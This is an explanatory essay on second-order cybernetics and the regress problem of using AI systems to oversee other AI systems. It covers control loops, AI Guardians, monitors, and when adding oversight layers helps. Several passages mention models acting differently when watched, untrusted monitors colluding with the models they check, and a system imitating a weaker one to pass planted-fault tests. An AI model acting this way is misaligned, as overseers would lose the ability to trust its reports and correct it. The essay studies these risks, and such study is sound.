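# Second-order cybernetics and the regress problem in overseeing AI with AI

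## What are second-order cybernetics and AI oversight?

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines, living things and organisations. Second-order cybernetics, a branch that took shape between about 1968 and 1975, applies that study to the researchers themselves and treats the observer as part of the system observed. AI oversight is the work of checking an artificial intelligence system and correcting or stopping it when it goes wrong. The overseer may be a person, a program or an institution. The two subjects are now connected because developers use AI systems to oversee other AI systems, and an AI overseer can also go wrong.

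### The control loop

The standard example in cybernetics is the thermostat. Someone sets a goal, say 20 °C. A sensor measures the room's temperature, and a switch compares the reading with the goal, turning the heater on if the room is too cold and off if it is too warm. The heater changes the temperature, the sensor measures the change, and the cycle repeats. Feedback is this return of a result to the device that helped produce it, and the whole circuit is a control loop. *Towards a Generalized Theory of Observers* (2025) treats the thermostat as a minimal observer because it senses, compares and acts.

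Engineers write such a loop as an equation, which *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives as u(t) = K(r(t) − y(t)). Here r(t) is the goal at time t, y(t) is the measured result, u(t) is the correction, and K is the gain, which sets how strongly the controller reacts to an error. If the goal is 20 and the gain is 2, a reading of 17 produces a correction of 6 units of heat, and a reading of 19 produces a correction of 2. A household thermostat is simpler and only switches the heat on or off. Without the measurement, the loop is open and nothing corrects the error. For example, a heater on a timer gives out the same heat in a mild week as in a frost.

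In *Second Order Cybernetics*, an encyclopedia chapter that was online by 2008, the cybernetician Ranulph Glanville argues that the heater controls the switch as much as the switch controls the heater, because the heater warms the sensor until the switch turns off. Most people would call the switch the controller, but on Glanville's view an observer assigns the roles of "controller" and "controlled", and the stability belongs to the loop as a whole. This matters more in oversight than in a heating system, because calling one part the supervisor does not guarantee that influence runs only from it to the parts it supervises.

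### From Wiener to von Foerster

The mathematician Norbert Wiener and his colleagues named cybernetics after the Greek word for a steersman. Wiener's 1948 book defined it as the study of control and communication "in the animal and the machine". The definition covers both because the same circular pattern occurs in each, whatever it is made of. Von Foerster (1991), in *Ethics and Second-Order Cybernetics*, describes this pattern as a loop in which a motor or muscle acts, a sensory organ registers something, and the organ's signals act back on the motor or muscle. A system with this loop behaves as if it had a purpose.

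The anthropologist Margaret Mead belonged to the group that established cybernetics at the Macy Conferences of 1946 to 1953. In a 1967 talk to the newly founded American Society for Cybernetics, she proposed that the society study itself as a system. In *Cybernetics of Cybernetics*, Mead (1968) asked ordinary questions about how many members the society wanted and from what groups, how it would avoid getting steadily older, and whether it should plan to die in ten years. By the society's own account, her suggestion received little attention. The title, which the physicist Heinz von Foerster had supplied, lasted.

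Von Foerster reused that title, with a wider meaning, for a 1974 book that contrasts the cybernetics of observed systems with the cybernetics of observing systems. A thermostat on a laboratory bench is an observed system. The thermostat and the engineer who studies it together form an observing system, so an explanation must also cover the engineer's choices of what to measure and where to draw the system's boundary. In an address also called *Cybernetics of Cybernetics*, von Foerster (1979) rejected the rule that a description must leave out the observer's properties. Without those properties, he argued, nobody is left to describe anything. He gave the example of judges trying to list the properties of an obscene object. If Mr. X calls a painting obscene, we learn a lot about Mr. X but very little about the painting.

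Von Foerster concluded from this that the claim to objectivity is nonsense. That is a stronger position than most engineers would accept or a study of oversight needs. Glanville argues more mildly that first-order cybernetics is the special case in which the observed system's effect on the observer is weak enough to ignore, much as Newton's physics is a usable special case of Einstein's. On this view, whether an overseer can be treated as outside the system is a question of degree that evidence can help answer.

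### Two meanings of "second-order"

Writers on AI use "second-order cybernetics" to mean two different things. In one usage, a controller controls another controller. A simple example is a program that lowers a thermostat's target temperature at night. Sileno (2024), in *Code-Driven Law NO, Normware SI!*, builds the case from Turing machines, which are simple formal models of a computer. One machine prints whatever symbol it finds in its register, a second machine writes to that register, and a programmer or a further machine can alter the second. Sileno says this additional level of control brings us to second-order cybernetics, though "second-order control" is a more exact name for it.

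The other usage is von Foerster's, in which the observer is part of the system. Neither meaning implies the other. The engineer who installs the night program can stay as far outside the heating system as before. A person reading a thermometer in a small closed room warms the room with body heat, even if there is no second controller.

The usages differ so much that two works from 2026 classify the same technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in opposite ways. RLHF is a common method of training language models. People rate or compare a model's answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. The reward model then scores many more answers, and training shifts the first model towards answers that score well.

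Wang and colleagues, who want to base AI agent engineering on cybernetics, count RLHF as second-order regulation because the reward model governs another model. They define a second-order regulator as a function R′: H → K(R), which takes the performance history H of an ordinary regulator R and chooses from K(R), the set of control laws available to R. They conclude that improving the reward model is likely to help more than spending the same effort on enlarging the model it governs, because errors in the reward model limit everything below it.

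Johnson (2026), in the doctoral thesis *Measuring the Machine*, classes RLHF as first-order, like the thermostat, because someone fixes the goal beforehand and the loop only adjusts outputs towards it. For Johnson, the second order starts with recognising that human raters bring their own norms and cultural habits, which shape the model. As with von Foerster's Mr. X, an annotator's rating of "harmful" carries information about the annotator as well as the answer.

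Each classification is sound in its own sense of the word, but confusion arises when a text switches between the two senses. Wang and colleagues introduce second-order cybernetics with von Foerster's point that observers are not external to what they study, then offer the function R′ as its formal statement. But R′ does not refer to an observer, and a regulator could satisfy the definition even if its designer remained entirely outside the system. Von Foerster may have contributed to the confusion, because he also described second-order cybernetics as "the control of control and the communication of communication".

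The two meanings raise different worries about oversight. Second-order control raises the question of who controls the top controller. In *The CASE Framework*, a scheme for companies that run many AI agents, Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) describe second-order cybernetics as the question of "who governs the governor". They propose measuring the oversight itself: whether alerts reach the right person in time, how override drills go, and how good the approval decisions are. They warn that without such measurement, a governor fails silently. But whoever or whatever takes the measurements and acts on them can also fail. This leads to the regress argument, which holds that every overseer needs an overseer, so adding another layer of oversight only moves the problem up a level.

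Von Foerster's meaning raises doubt about whether an overseer can stand outside the system. If the overseer is part of the system, its reports depend on its own makeup and on what the overseen system does to it, no matter how many layers are above or below. Von Foerster accepted that observation could be circular, with no outermost observer.

### How people oversee an AI system

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) illustrates the doubt with a factory example. An automated line makes a product, and a human inspector rejects the bad items. A manager can treat this as two parts, a machine and its overseer, or as one system that includes the inspector. Manheim and Homewood leave the choice to management but insist that it has practical effects. For example, if the inspector is part of the system, a tired inspector is a defect of the system, and anyone who assesses the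 line has to assess the inspector too.

Manheim and Homewood also distinguish control, which acts before or during operation to prevent failures, from oversight, which reviews what has happened or sets policy. In everyday usage, people call both "oversight", and the two depend on each other, since an alarm can't prevent a failure unless somebody can act on it.

Oversight of an AI model starts in training, where ratings of its answers steer what it learns. Before release, testers try to provoke harmful or forbidden behaviour, which is called red-teaming, and developers then fix the problems the testers find or arrange to monitor for them. Once the model is in use, people or programs may read its outputs as they appear, or rely on a detector that alerts a person to something unusual. Reviews of past decisions, and appeals from people harmed by them, can catch some of what the monitors missed.

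The final safeguard is the power to stop the system. Telukunta and colleagues call for switches that halt either one group of agents or the whole fleet, named roles with the right to use them, and quarterly drills with a record of how long the halt took. An organisation could most easily skip the drills, but without them it can only presume that the switches work.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides human oversight into four steps: monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding, and intervening. These are the same parts as in the control loop, with a person in place of the switch. Its main example is a hospital that uses an AI tool to read scans. A radiologist notices a false result, judges that it endangers the patient, and changes the report. A clinical safety officer looks at the pattern across many cases, which no single radiologist sees. A governance committee can limit the tool to certain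 groups of patients, and the clinical lead can suspend its use. The example therefore has several layers, connected by reports from one overseer to another. The safety officer sees trends on a dashboard, which may never show an error that no radiologist noticed.

### Why AI now does part of the checking

Unlike a radiologist, who has time to look at each scan, the people overseeing many AI systems can't check every output. Language-model agents, which plan a task, use software tools and act on the results, now take thousands of reasoning steps in a single long task, according to Wang and colleagues. Telukunta and colleagues, who have operated such agents in large companies, describe fleets of them that produce more work than any human team can inspect.

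The work of overseeing AI agents grows faster than the number of agents, because agents that share memory and tools can pass errors to one another. Two hundred agents form 19,900 possible pairs and four hundred form 79,800, so doubling the number of agents roughly quadruples the number of pairs in which one could mislead the other. Not every pair interacts in practice, and a company can keep groups of agents apart, but the number of staff who watch them does not grow at that rate. Telukunta and colleagues cite the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's law that a regulator needs enough different responses for the disturbances it faces. They propose three tiers: routine problems resolve automatically, an AI system investigates what remains, and people decide the cases that reach them.

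Speed is the other reason. Manheim and Homewood point out that engineers have long used automatic control for things like fuel-injector pumps, because the pumps work too quickly for a person to supervise. An engineer can specify in advance what a pump may do, but nobody has a complete specification for a system that writes software or answers arbitrary questions. Checking such a system therefore requires judgement, and a second language model is the obvious candidate to supply it at machine speed.

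AI already does such work at several points. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a variant of RLHF, a model gives the ratings that people would otherwise give during training. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) compares several existing ways to check a model's behaviour. An overseer can question the model about its own conduct, which works only as far as the model is honest and has accurate self-knowledge. The overseer can also have a different, more capable model read the transcript, or use an activation oracle, a model that answers questions about another model from the numbers inside that model's network as it runs. Some of this research belongs to scalable oversight, which seeks methods for weaker overseers to supervise stronger systems.

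Replacing a human overseer with an AI may also change the behaviour being observed. *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) reports that language models write more formally when someone is watching, and that the effect depends on whether the watcher is a human or an AI. The authors warn that an AI auditor may therefore see behaviour closer to what the model does unwatched. For some purposes that would be an advantage. A change in writing style is far from hidden misconduct, but it shows that the overseer can affect the model it oversees, an influence that first-order cybernetics leaves out.

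*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* proposes a method that brings the observer even closer to what it observes. The observer has a separate role from the assistant it reports on, but both run on the same weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. Sharing weights is attractive because it gives the observer access to what goes on inside the assistant, but it is risky because a fault in those weights is also a fault in the observer. To test whether sharing weights helps, the researchers also trained larger models, with their own weights, on the same descriptions of the assistant.

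## What does the regress argument claim?

In 2016 the sociologist Amitai Etzioni and the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, proposed using AI to keep other AI within the law. Such proposals are open to the regress argument. The Etzionis raised it themselves and admitted they had no full answer.

### The AI Guardians

Etzioni and Etzioni (2016), in *To Keep AI Safe — Use AI*, called for "a second-order AI software that will police AI". They meant second-order control, and compared it to security software, which already monitors other software. Their example is an imaginary bank sued for refusing loans to African Americans whose credit scores matched those of white applicants it accepted. The bank has left these decisions to an AI program for three years, and it told the program's designers to leave out race and anything that could stand in for race, such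 as ZIP codes. The court has to find out whether somebody ignored the instruction or the program picked up the pattern from its data.

Etzioni and Etzioni (2016), in *Keeping AI Legal*, argue that a human expert could not settle this, because nobody can trace how such a program reaches a decision. They would therefore divide AI into operational programs, which do the work, and oversight programs, or "AI Guardians", which examine it. Their *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values*, in Communications of the ACM, lists several kinds of guardian. An interrogator might find out why a company's drones keep crashing, and an auditor might review the treatment decisions that a hospital's software recommends. A monitor in a self-driving car would keep the car from learning to speed from other drivers. An enforcer could warn a military contractor about repeated hacking and suspend its security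 clearance if it ignored the warnings. They add "ethics bots", which would learn an owner's moral preferences and steer the owner's machines accordingly.

The Etzionis say a guardian need not be more intelligent than the system it oversees, only capable enough that the system cannot outwit it. They compare it to a household circuit breaker, which is reliable though far simpler than the wiring and appliances it protects, and which a person can trip in an emergency. The comparison suits the speed monitor better than the interrogator, because a breaker responds to one measurable quantity, whereas the interrogator in the bank case has to work out where a bias came from. In *Keeping AI Legal*, the Etzionis themselves expect guardians to become smarter as operational programs improve.

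Amitai and Oren Etzioni's main answer to who guards the AI guardians is that people have the last say and every system, guardians included, has an off switch. They also want power divided among guardians so that no single AI is all-powerful, though this design has its own difficulties. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, they consider whether guardians face the same problems as the systems they oversee. They reply that guardians have a different purpose, that unreliable ones would lose their reputation and users, as bad auditors do, and that there is room for a third layer. But they know of no way to build a perfect system, and in *Keeping AI Legal* they call the off switch the best we can hope for.

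The off switch fits awkwardly with their case for guardians. They want guardians because no person can follow how a learning system changes, let alone in real time. But a person with an off switch has to know when to use it, and in their scheme that knowledge comes largely from the guardians. If a guardian wrongly reports that all is well, the person won't use the switch.

### The argument in numbered steps

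The argument has three premises and two conclusions:

1. An AI system may fail in ways its users cannot detect.
2. Any overseer able to detect those failures may itself fail in ways its users cannot detect.
3. Whatever may fail in this way needs an overseer.
4. Therefore the system needs an overseer, that overseer needs another, and so on without end.
5. Therefore a further layer only moves the problem up a level and does not solve it.

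The Etzionis' own reasoning supports premise 2, since a guardian able to interpret the bank's program would probably be another opaque learning system. The premise is false wherever a device as simple as a circuit breaker is enough for detection, because users can test such a device directly.

Step 4 also needs the assumption that nothing may oversee itself, either directly or through others. The premises require every overseer to have an overseer, but without this assumption, two overseers could meet that requirement by checking each other, and the chain would not have to be endless.

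The move from step 4 to step 5 is harder to defend. In his sixth satire, the Roman poet Juvenal asked who would guard the guards a husband hires to watch an unfaithful wife. The philosopher Jan Willem Wieland reconstructs this original case in two ways in *Proto-Regress Argument Schemas*. In one, if every unreliable person has a guardian and every guardian is unreliable, there must be infinitely many guardians. But the world contains only finitely many, say nineteen, so some unreliable person has no guardian. This conclusion is modest and holds for any real oversight arrangement, where somebody or something always goes unchecked.

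Wieland's other reconstruction, which is much closer to step 5, concludes that hiring guardians never gets anyone guarded. It depends on the premise that a guardian does not count as guarding anyone until someone has guarded the guardian. That premise is plausible if "guarded" means guaranteed safe, but false if it means safer than before, because a fallible night watchman still stops some burglars even if nobody watches him.

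### Four problems that can move upward

The premises speak only of failure, but an overseer can fail in several ways, and not every remedy works for all of them.

Error is the simplest kind of failure, where the guardian tries to do its job but misses something. Developers can measure error by planting known faults and counting how many the guardian finds, so it is a matter of degree, and one layer can make fewer errors than the layer below it.

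Juvenal worried that guardians would have bad motives. The Etzionis set this worry aside for AI, saying that guardians "have no motives or interests of their own". Researchers no longer take that for granted. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, notes that the safety case for using an untrusted model as a monitor depends on whether it could collude with the model it watches. Mahran also proves, within a simplified model of evaluation, that a system which draws every distinction its evaluator draws, and perhaps more, can exactly imitate a weaker one. The proof shows that this is possible, but isn't evidence that any given system does it. If a guardian with bad motives did, it could pass the planted-fault test and still let real faults through, so its measured error rate would not apply to real faults.

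Opacity means that the guardian may be working perfectly, but nobody below it can tell. In Mahran's model, an agent can rule out a supervisor that sees less than it does. It can confirm that a supervisor sees more only if the supervisor chooses to show it, and even then it does not learn whether the supervisor's extra judgements are right. One remedy is to make results checkable without trusting whoever produced them. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) calls the regress the "recursive oversight" problem and proposes output verification, which lets an outside auditor run a specific test on a computation and confirm that the test ran correctly. The auditor then relies less on others to vouch for the auditing tool. This works only for properties that someone can turn into a test.

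Choosing goals is a separate problem, because it can remain even if every guardian is accurate, honest and easy to inspect. A monitor can hold a driverless car to the speed limit, but the Etzionis think the car should be able to break the limit when a passenger is seriously ill. Another monitor could check how well the first one applies the rule, but someone has to decide what the rule is. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, argue that people or institutions must keep the authority to set and revise goals, even where machines do the routine checking. Their argument covers AI systems that serve human purposes, and their conclusion depends heavily on that premise. It also leaves open whether the people or institutions with this authority will choose well.

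### When is a regress a problem?

Philosophers distinguish vicious regresses, which count against a theory, from benign ones, which do not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* gives the natural numbers as a harmless case. Every number has a successor, so the series never ends, but few people have found that worrying. A structurally similar series, in which every event has an earlier event as its cause, looks objectionable because there is good evidence that past time is finite. Nolan (2001), in *What's Wrong with Infinite Regresses?*, argues that regresses can be vicious for several different reasons and that in some cases the verdict depends on weighing advantages and disadvantages. The same weighing is useful for oversight, where every layer takes money and time, so a long chain can be a bad idea even if each layer helps a little.

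Wieland (2011), in *Filling a Typical Gap in a Regress Argument*, shows that whether a regress leads to failure depends on the task. He starts from the philosopher David Armstrong's image of a man who presses down a bulge in a carpet, only for it to reappear elsewhere. The man has succeeded if his task was to remove that particular bulge. If he has to remove every bulge as it appears, he can carry on indefinitely without contradicting his instructions. He fails only if he has to finish the job, flatten all the bulges at once, or avoid shifting the problem.

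A software company that fixes faults as its overseers find them will never finish, but that is normal maintenance. The regress is vicious for a company that must prove, before release, that no undetected fault remains anywhere in the system or its overseers, because that task has to be finished.

Wieland suspects that shifting the problem is what makes a regress a regress, but he knows of no general test for when shifting is bad. For oversight, a fairly natural test is to compare the problem before and after the shift. An overseer's undetected failures may be rarer or less harmful than those of the system it oversees. The carpet image obscures this possibility because it suggests that the new bulge is as big as the old one.

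The encyclopedia entry also has an analogy that favours the regress argument. Anne borrows a bag of sugar from Breanna, who borrowed it from Craig, who borrowed it from Devi, and so on for ever. Each person can say where they got the sugar, yet nobody has given any up, so we can't explain how there is any sugar in the chain at all. Trust in AI overseers would be just as hard to explain if each overseer's only credential were the approval of the one above. But an overseer can also earn trust without that approval, for example through a record of finding planted faults.

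### Three ways the chain can go

Anyone who asks for a reason, and then for a reason for that reason, has three options: go on forever, go in a circle, or stop at something unproved. Philosophers trace this trilemma to the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus, who used it against claims to knowledge. It applies equally to oversight, and the Etzionis' replies use all three options. Their third layer of overseers is a first step in an endless series, guardians that check one another form a circle, and human authority and the off switch are stopping points.

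*Keeping an Eye on AI* also allows for the first option, since its framework lets the oversight layer consist of further layers of oversight. Nobody can build infinitely many layers, so a real arrangement has to stop or loop back. Mahran points out that the regress "need not be infinite" to cause trouble. If there are finitely many possible inputs, a chain of ever more discerning evaluators reaches the most discerning one possible after finitely many steps, but nothing in the chain can certify that the last evaluator is that good. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives a formal proof of a related claim, using computability theory.

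The regress argument therefore rules out an unconditional guarantee. Anyone who promises that an AI system is safe because other AI systems check it is relying on some trusted base, whether or not they say so. But there can be good evidence for trusting that base even without proof. Engineers can't prove that a particular circuit breaker will trip tonight, but they have very good evidence that breakers of its type do.

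### What would make the problem shrink?

A calculation by Li and colleagues shows how much a checker can reduce errors even if nothing checks it. Suppose a task has 100 steps and each step has at least a 95% chance of being right, provided the earlier ones were. The chance of a run with no mistakes could then be as low as 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If a single check at the end repairs a wrong result at least 99% of the time and leaves right results alone, the chance of a wrong final result falls to at most about 1%. The figures are illustrative, and 99% is generous, but step 5 of the regress argument would be false in any case like this one.

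Real checkers also damage sound work. Let f be the share of outputs that are faulty when they reach a layer, r the share of those faults that the layer misses, and a the share of sound outputs that it spoils. The faulty share afterwards is

f′ = r·f + a·(1 − f).

If 5% of outputs are faulty, an overseer that misses one fault in ten and spoils one sound output in a thousand reduces the faulty share to about 0.6%. A second identical layer reduces it to 0.16% and a third to 0.12%. More layers barely help because the share cannot fall below about 0.11%, where each layer creates as many faults as it removes. Even these figures are optimistic, since they assume that the faults one layer missed are no harder for the next layer to find.

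For a further layer to shrink the problem, several things have to be true.

- **It can tell apart cases that the existing layers confuse.** Mahran gives the example of a judge who grades worked solutions by their final answer alone. With ten possible answers and reasoning that is either valid or flawed, there are twenty kinds of solution, and the judge can distinguish only ten. A second observer who looks only at the reasoning can distinguish just two kinds, yet together they can tell all twenty apart. The new layer does not have to be more discerning overall, but it does need to notice something the others miss.
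- **It has the information it needs.** If two runs leave the same record and only one has drifted from its goal, Li and colleagues point out, no number of monitors reading that record can tell which. Likewise, a reference to an invented paper can look exactly like a real one until somebody searches the literature.
- **It removes more harm than it adds.** The Etzionis mention drivers who complained that automatic emergency brakes stopped their cars for no reason and endangered the cars around them.
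- **The system below does not control everything the overseer sees.** On Mahran's analysis, a model that can falsify one source of evidence, such as its written reasoning, can hide only what the other sources also miss, provided the overseer compares them.
- **Its own failures are easier to find than the ones it looks for.** This is what makes the circuit breaker a good guardian. Li and colleagues put proof checking and the reconciliation of financial settlements among the tasks that machines can verify output by output, which leaves people to check mainly that the specification says what they meant.

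None of these conditions determines who should choose the goal. More checking can reveal that two people want different things from a system, but deciding between them takes authority, and an extra layer of AI has that authority only if someone gives it.

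## How does second-order cybernetics answer the regress?

Writers on second-order cybernetics hold that control and observation are circular, so a chain of overseers has no top and doesn't need one. They reject the regress argument's assumption that oversight is a line, with each overseer above whatever it checks. Of the sceptics' three options (go on for ever, go in a circle, or stop at something unproved), they choose the circle.

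### Control in a circle

Glanville's *Chasing the Blame* (1995) raises Juvenal's question of who guards the guards and again answers it with the thermostat, whose heater also controls the switch. Glanville had made the same point in *Inside every white box there are two black boxes* (1982), and in *A (Cybernetic) Musing* (2012) he calls the controlled part "the controller of the controller".

Almost everyone calls the switch the controller, which Glanville attributes to a habit from physics. The switch uses far less energy than the heater, and people tend to say that the part using less energy controls the part using more. If we follow the messages between them instead of the energy, neither part comes first.

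AI monitoring can contain the same kind of loop. Suppose a company runs a monitor over a coding agent and adjusts the monitor every week to reduce false alarms. If the agent writes a lot of odd but harmless code, the company will make the monitor more tolerant. The agent's output then shapes the monitor, even though the organisation chart shows only the monitor influencing the agent.

But control in a circular arrangement can still be unequal. A person who turns a thermostat's dial from 20 °C to 22 °C changes what the whole loop does, and the heater can't turn the dial back. Glanville allows for crudely one-directional systems, such as a dictator controlling a crowd, though he adds that anyone in front of a crowd knows how the crowd controls them. So even if the rest of an oversight arrangement is circular, it still matters who sets its target.

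### Why stop at the second order?

In *Disorder/Order*, von Foerster (2003) uses "closure" for operations that work repeatedly on their own results, and for observers who belong to the system they observe. He gave an everyday example in his 1991 lecture. He looked up "word" in a dictionary and found "utterance", then looked up "utterance" and found that it meant expressing something through words, which brought him back to the word he started with.

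After that lecture his interviewer, Yveline Rey, asked whether she could go on to a third-order cybernetics. Von Foerster said she could, but "it would not create anything new", because anyone who moves to the second order has already stepped into a circle that closes on itself. In his example, a first-order question is what purpose a machine serves, and a second-order question is what purpose the idea of purpose serves. The second question already applies the concept to itself, and a third order would only do so again.

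Glanville reaches the same conclusion by counting orders. A researcher can study a system from outside or as a participant. A system that already includes an observer is second-order. Studying it from outside seems to create a third order, but the researcher's stance is the ordinary first-order one, so Glanville collapses the third order into the first. Studying it as a participant seems to create a fourth order, which collapses into the second. Since every higher order reduces to one of these two stances, Glanville concludes that the danger of an endless regress disappears.

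This argument concerns how many ways of observing there are, whereas the regress argument concerns what observers miss. An outside auditor who inspects a hospital's AI committee observes in the same way as any other outside inspector, but may still find a forged record that the committee overlooked. A third overseer can therefore be useful without adding a third kind of observation. It can also be wrong, and the collapse of orders does not prevent that.

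Glanville had already described a regress of observers in his 1975 doctoral thesis. He argued that a thing can belong to a universe of observation only if something observes it. The observer must also belong, so it needs an observer too. Nothing observes the last observer in the chain, so it does not belong, and neither does anything else in the chain, because everything else depends on it. This regress has the same form as the strict version of Juvenal's problem, in which hiring guardians never gets anyone guarded.

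Glanville describes two ways out of the regress. The first member of the chain could observe the last, but he objects that this works only outside time, since each member has to exist before it can observe the next. He prefers to let every member observe itself, so that it depends on nothing else. He calls a member that observes itself an Object, and warns that this is an abstract construct that doesn't imply physical things are alive.

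The objection about time matters less for AI oversight, because two programs that are already running can check each other in turn, much as institutions monitor one another. Self-observation, however, applies poorly to AI oversight, because an Object qualifies by observing itself, even inaccurately. A language model that rereads its own answer and repeats the original mistake would meet that condition without making its users any safer.

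Von Foerster pointed out that the eye has a blind spot, but people do not see a dark patch there, so they do not notice anything missing. He used the term "second-order deficiency" for this failure to see that we do not see. He thought it needed a second-order therapy, but looking again with the same eye is unlikely to provide one.

### Endless recursion with a stable result

Von Foerster's most useful idea for the regress is a mathematical one, that an operation applied repeatedly to its own result may reach a stable result. He named such results with the German word *eigen*, meaning "own", because they belong to the operation itself. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) uses "eigenform" for the pattern that stays the same and "eigenbehaviour" for the process that produces it. On von Foerster's account, a familiar object such as a chair is a stable result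 of this kind. A person looks, moves and looks again until further rounds change nothing. In *Eigenform*, the mathematician Louis Kauffman adds that this account need not deny an underlying reality from which the objects come.

Choe (2007), in *Objects*, a set of lecture slides on von Foerster's paper, gives an arithmetic example. The rule is to halve a number and add one:

x → x/2 + 1

Starting from 4, the rule gives 3, then 2.5, 2.25 and 2.125, and the eleventh result is about 2.001. Starting from 0, it gives 1, then 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, and the eleventh result is about 1.999. Both sequences approach 2, because each step halves the distance from 2:

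x/2 + 1 − 2 = (x − 2)/2

At exactly 2 the rule returns 2, so another round changes nothing.

The example shows that an endless series can have a definite result, that a few steps can come close to it, and that the starting value need not be right. Some chains of overseers behave this way. With the identical layers that each miss one fault in ten and spoil one sound output in a thousand, the faulty share settles at about 0.11% whether it starts at 5% or at 50%. In such a chain the problem shrinks as it moves up, although no layer is the final authority.

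The rule makes the sequences settle at 2. *Eigenbehavior and Symbols* (Rocha, 1996) explains that the stable value and the operation define each other. The operation that all the observers perform is the trusted base of the arrangement, so everybody has to trust it, without having to trust the first or last observer.

### Stable but wrong

Krippendorff's dictionary entry *Eigen Value* uses a different rule, (x + 1)/2, which settles at 1. The two rules are equally stable and differ only in whether they add 1 before or after halving. If the right answer is 2, Krippendorff's rule always settles on the wrong answer, even when it starts at 2, which it changes to 1.5 and then 1.25.

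A thermostat can fail in the same way. If its sensor reads three degrees too high and someone sets the dial to 20 °C, the thermostat will hold the room at 17 °C. Bad overseers can do much worse. Suppose each layer misses nine faults in ten and spoils one sound output in ten. If 5% of outputs are faulty at the start, the first layer raises the share to 14% and the second to about 21%. Further layers bring it towards a limit of 50%.

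Other recursions never settle. Starting from 0, the rule x → 2x + 1 gives 1, 3, 7 and 15, and starting from −2, it gives −3, −5 and −9. Only −1 stays fixed, because each step doubles a number's distance from −1. If every overseer in a chain sent up two alerts for each one it received and added one of its own, the tenth would send up 1,023 alerts even if the system at the bottom raised none, and the people receiving them would probably stop reading them.

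In an abstract for a talk also titled *Eigenform*, Kauffman says that at an abstract level every recursion has a fixed point, and calls this both enlightening and frustrating. Engineers have more reason to be frustrated, because a fixed point can exist and still be useless if the loop moves away from it after the smallest error, as it does from −1.

Glanville's principles of second-order cybernetics include the claim that a system's stability comes from within it and not "from comparison to an external reference". That is a reasonable account of stability, but a comparison with something outside the loop is what would expose the bad sensor.

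The neuroscientist Karl Pribram raised a similar difficulty in the discussion after *Disorder/Order*. If people construct their own reality, he asked, why did things happen in his laboratory that surprised him? Von Foerster replied that Pribram was inventive enough to invent even his surprises. This hardly answers the question, because to an engineer a surprise may be the first sign that a stable arrangement has settled into the wrong state.

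Von Foerster is more convincing when he denies that anyone observes from outside the world altogether. An overseer doesn't need such a standpoint, but does need a source of evidence outside the loop under test. For example, a second thermometer not connected to the switch can reveal the error, even though it hangs in the same room and could itself be faulty.

### Who answers for the system?

Von Foerster's main concern was moral. If observers cannot remove themselves from what they observe, they are responsible for their observations and for what they do with them. He disliked the scientific habit of replacing "I observed" with "it can be observed", because "it" cannot be responsible for anything. He made the same complaint about hierarchies, where everyone can say that someone else gave the order.

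A chain of AI overseers offers many opportunities to shift responsibility. The company can point to its monitor, the monitor's supplier to a model that audited it, and the auditor's developer to a benchmark. On the cyberneticians' view, those who chose, designed or relied on each overseer remain responsible for having done so.

Von Foerster supports this by distinguishing questions whose answers are fixed by rules, such as whether 3,396,714 is divisible by two, from questions whose answers are not. He argued that people really decide only the second kind, because the choice of rules has already decided the first. In oversight, a program can work out whether a risk score exceeds a threshold, but someone has to choose how many missed dangers to accept in return for fewer false alarms, and they can't hand that choice to the program that applies it.

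This has two difficulties as a basis for oversight. First, von Foerster thought that people who see themselves as participants can tell only themselves what to do. But laws and safety rules are instructions to other people, and they have to bind even a developer who feels no responsibility. Second, Glanville wants people to accept responsibility without apportioning blame. That may help colleagues report mistakes, but when everyone in the loop is responsible, it is easy for nobody to act, and a patient harmed by a faulty system needs to know who will put it right.

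Accepting responsibility also does not make anyone better at finding faults. A conscientious engineer may look harder and still miss a hidden defect. The cyberneticians explain well who chooses the goals, but they do little to resolve the problems of error and opacity.

### Proposals for a third order

Several writers have proposed a third order of cybernetics. Glanville reports that Robert Vallée suggested moving from observed systems to observing and then to acting. Glanville doubts that acting is a separate step, because observing is a kind of action. Johnson's third order includes the social and institutional setting of both the machine and its observers. Mancilla, in *Introduction to Sociocybernetics (Part 3)*, adds a fourth order for systems that observe themselves.

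The most direct challenge to von Foerster comes from Mick Ashby, who looks after the digital archive of the earlier cybernetician W. Ross Ashby. In *Problems with Abstract Observers and Advantages of a Model-Centric Paradigm* (2022), he objects that the term "observer" leaves out the purpose of observing. An auditor watches a company to see whether it breaks the law, while a modeller watches it to predict its behaviour, so they need different information. Ashby thinks von Foerster's vague term split cybernetics in 1974 into a science of regulated systems and a philosophy of little practical use.

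Ashby starts instead from the models a regulator needs. A first-order regulator has a model of the system it regulates. A second-order regulator also has a model of itself. His example is the committee that sets US interest rates, which normally meets every six weeks and has to consider how long it will be before it can change the rate again. A third-order regulator adds a model of acceptable behaviour.

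Each of Ashby's regulators has a purpose, a model, an observer that supplies the model with data, a decision-making part and a channel for acting on the decision. In the third-order regulator, the extra observer looks at an action the system has selected but not yet carried out. The decision-making part predicts the outcome, compares it with the model of acceptable behaviour and vetoes the action if the outcome is unacceptable. The system then has to plan again. Ashby speculates that manufacturers could add general-purpose AI supervisors of this kind to robots and other AI products.

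On this basis Ashby calls von Foerster's claim that a third order adds nothing "demonstrably false". He also rejects Glanville's collapse, because a model of acceptable behaviour is not the same as a model of oneself. But von Foerster and Glanville are counting the stances an observer can take, while Ashby is counting the jobs a regulator does. Ashby agrees that merely adding a third abstract observer on top of two others would be worthless.

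Ashby's design is the more useful of the two for an engineer, but it doesn't end the regress. The veto is only as good as the prediction and the model behind it, and he says that none of the three observers observes itself. By "ethical" he means acceptable under the rules of the surrounding culture, so the rules can also be bad. He warns that a child who sees cruelty go unpunished may come to accept it. A machine that learned its model from poor examples could go wrong in a similar way and consistently veto the wrong actions.

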